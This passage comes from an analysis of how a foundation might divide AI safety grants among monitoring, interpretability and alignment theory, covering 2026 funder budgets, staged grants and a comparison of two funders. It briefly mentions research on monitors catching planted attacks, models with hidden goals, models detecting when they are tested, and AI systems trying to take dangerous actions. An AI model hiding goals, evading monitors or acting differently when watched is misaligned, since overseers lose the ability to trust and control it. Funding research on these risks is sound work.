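Personal fit can outweigh the ranking. Under the early forecast, monitoring scores 2.8 and theory 2.2, so theory is still the better choice for a researcher who would be more than 1.27 times as productive there. Under the balanced forecast, monitoring is the better choice only for someone who would be more than about 1.39 times as productive in it. Differences in talent, training and contacts are often larger than that, so two people with the same forecast can rightly join different agendas.

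Ord told 80,000 Hours that he agreed with most of Ryan Greenblatt's case for short timelines and thought Greenblatt was right to work on short timelines himself, but that the case doesn't apply to everyone. A person with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 may have a good reason to pursue it. Someone who has already spent a year on such a path may have better odds than a newcomer.

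Donors and people choosing what to work on also have to adjust for what others are doing, which is changing quickly in 2026. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy expects to go from $60 million to $350 million, the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million, and Macroscopic from $30 million to $100 million. Together, the four rise from $490 million to $1.7 billion, though some money may be counted twice where one funder gives through another. If funding for every agenda grew about 3.5-fold, an extra dollar would achieve less than a third as much everywhere and the ranking would stay the same. If most of the new money went to monitoring, monitoring would fall in the ranking, and a foundation using last year's budgets would miss the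 change.

However, big funders leave gaps. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that most activities that would make advanced AI go better have no significant project behind them, mainly because nobody sends the organisation promising applications. A target share of funding is no use if no teams exist to receive it. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows a few good opportunities that others can't see. The argument supports its authors' own scheme for part-time grantmakers, but it follows from diminishing returns and limited personal networks.

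### Funding in stages

The foundation could commit only part of its money now. Suppose again that theory's long-scenario score is equally likely to be 4 or 12, and that a one-year pilot costing $1 million would show which. The pilot is also theory research, worth about 0.3 units. The other $9 million then goes to theory or interpretability, depending on the result, and is worth 3.2 units on average. The total is almost 3.6 units, compared with 3.2 for giving theory everything today. This advantage disappears if a year's delay reduces the value of the later grant by 11% or more, which is quite possible under the early forecast.

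Stages work only if the foundation decides in advance what would change its mind. A schedule might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Agenda | First grant | Give more if | Give less if | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $1 million | The monitor catches 95% of planted attacks by an unfamiliar agent | It catches under 80% when a stronger model is released | After 6 months |
| Interpretability | $1 million | The method finds hidden goals that tests of behaviour miss | A simpler method does as well | After 12 months |
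| Alignment theory | $1 million | Company engineers can say how they would use the theory | Its main assumption fails for current systems | After 18 months |

The foundation holds the remaining $7 million until the reviews. It should also name outside events that would prompt an earlier review, such as a large new funder entering one of the agendas. Writing the thresholds before the results arrive makes it harder for a sympathetic grant officer to call every result encouraging.

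Small first grants suit work that usually fails but occasionally succeeds on a large scale. EA Funds gives this reason for its Transformative AI Fund, where it expects most grants to achieve little or nothing and a few large successes to make up for the rest. The UK's AI Security Institute has also made small grants to find out what works. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announces 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting infrastructure and social systems.

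The main danger of staged funding is that it favours research with quick results. A theorist may have little to show after 18 months even if the work is going well, and few good researchers will leave a secure job for a one-year grant. Funders could guarantee salaries for several years and make only expansion depend on results. The ELLIS Institute (2026) reports that the UK's Alignment Project awarded a similar grant, which supports five full-time researchers for two years to study whether models can detect when they are being tested.

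### How two funders spread their money

The two largest differences between Coefficient Giving and the Alignment Project are the size of their grants and how they handle timelines.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Most of its AI teams focus on a theme and hedge across timelines, while a separate team plans for transformative AI within the next few years. This resembles the portfolio of specialists that Ord recommends. Coefficient Giving also thinks most of its work would be worth doing on long timelines, so being wrong about the date would do less harm.

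It doesn't always start small. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research, which would be up to 16% of $1 billion in annual spending. It also committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI. It started smaller with an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, approving an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years. That is a strong objection to staging grants slowly, although a funder with a billion dollars can absorb a failed $10 million grant far more easily than the foundation can.

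An older count suggests that making many grants doesn't guarantee a spread across agendas. Longterm Wiki cites an outside analysis of $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2024, which found that 68% of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks. The analysis covered a narrower set of grants than the $168 million total. Longterm Wiki also reports that Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 research areas in 2025, with a budget of about $40 million.

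The Alignment Project divides a much smaller sum into smaller grants. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The average grant is roughly £450,000. Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution is several times the size of the whole round. The project's funding comes from governments, companies and philanthropists, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

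The Alignment Project divides its funding by problem instead of by date. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and designing systems that don't try. Monitoring fits the first and alignment theory the second, so the project supports both without having to rank them. However, its grantees can rely less on follow-up money. The government announced a second round in February 2026, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. A foundation that planned to make only first grants and leave the larger ones to the Alignment Project would need another partner.
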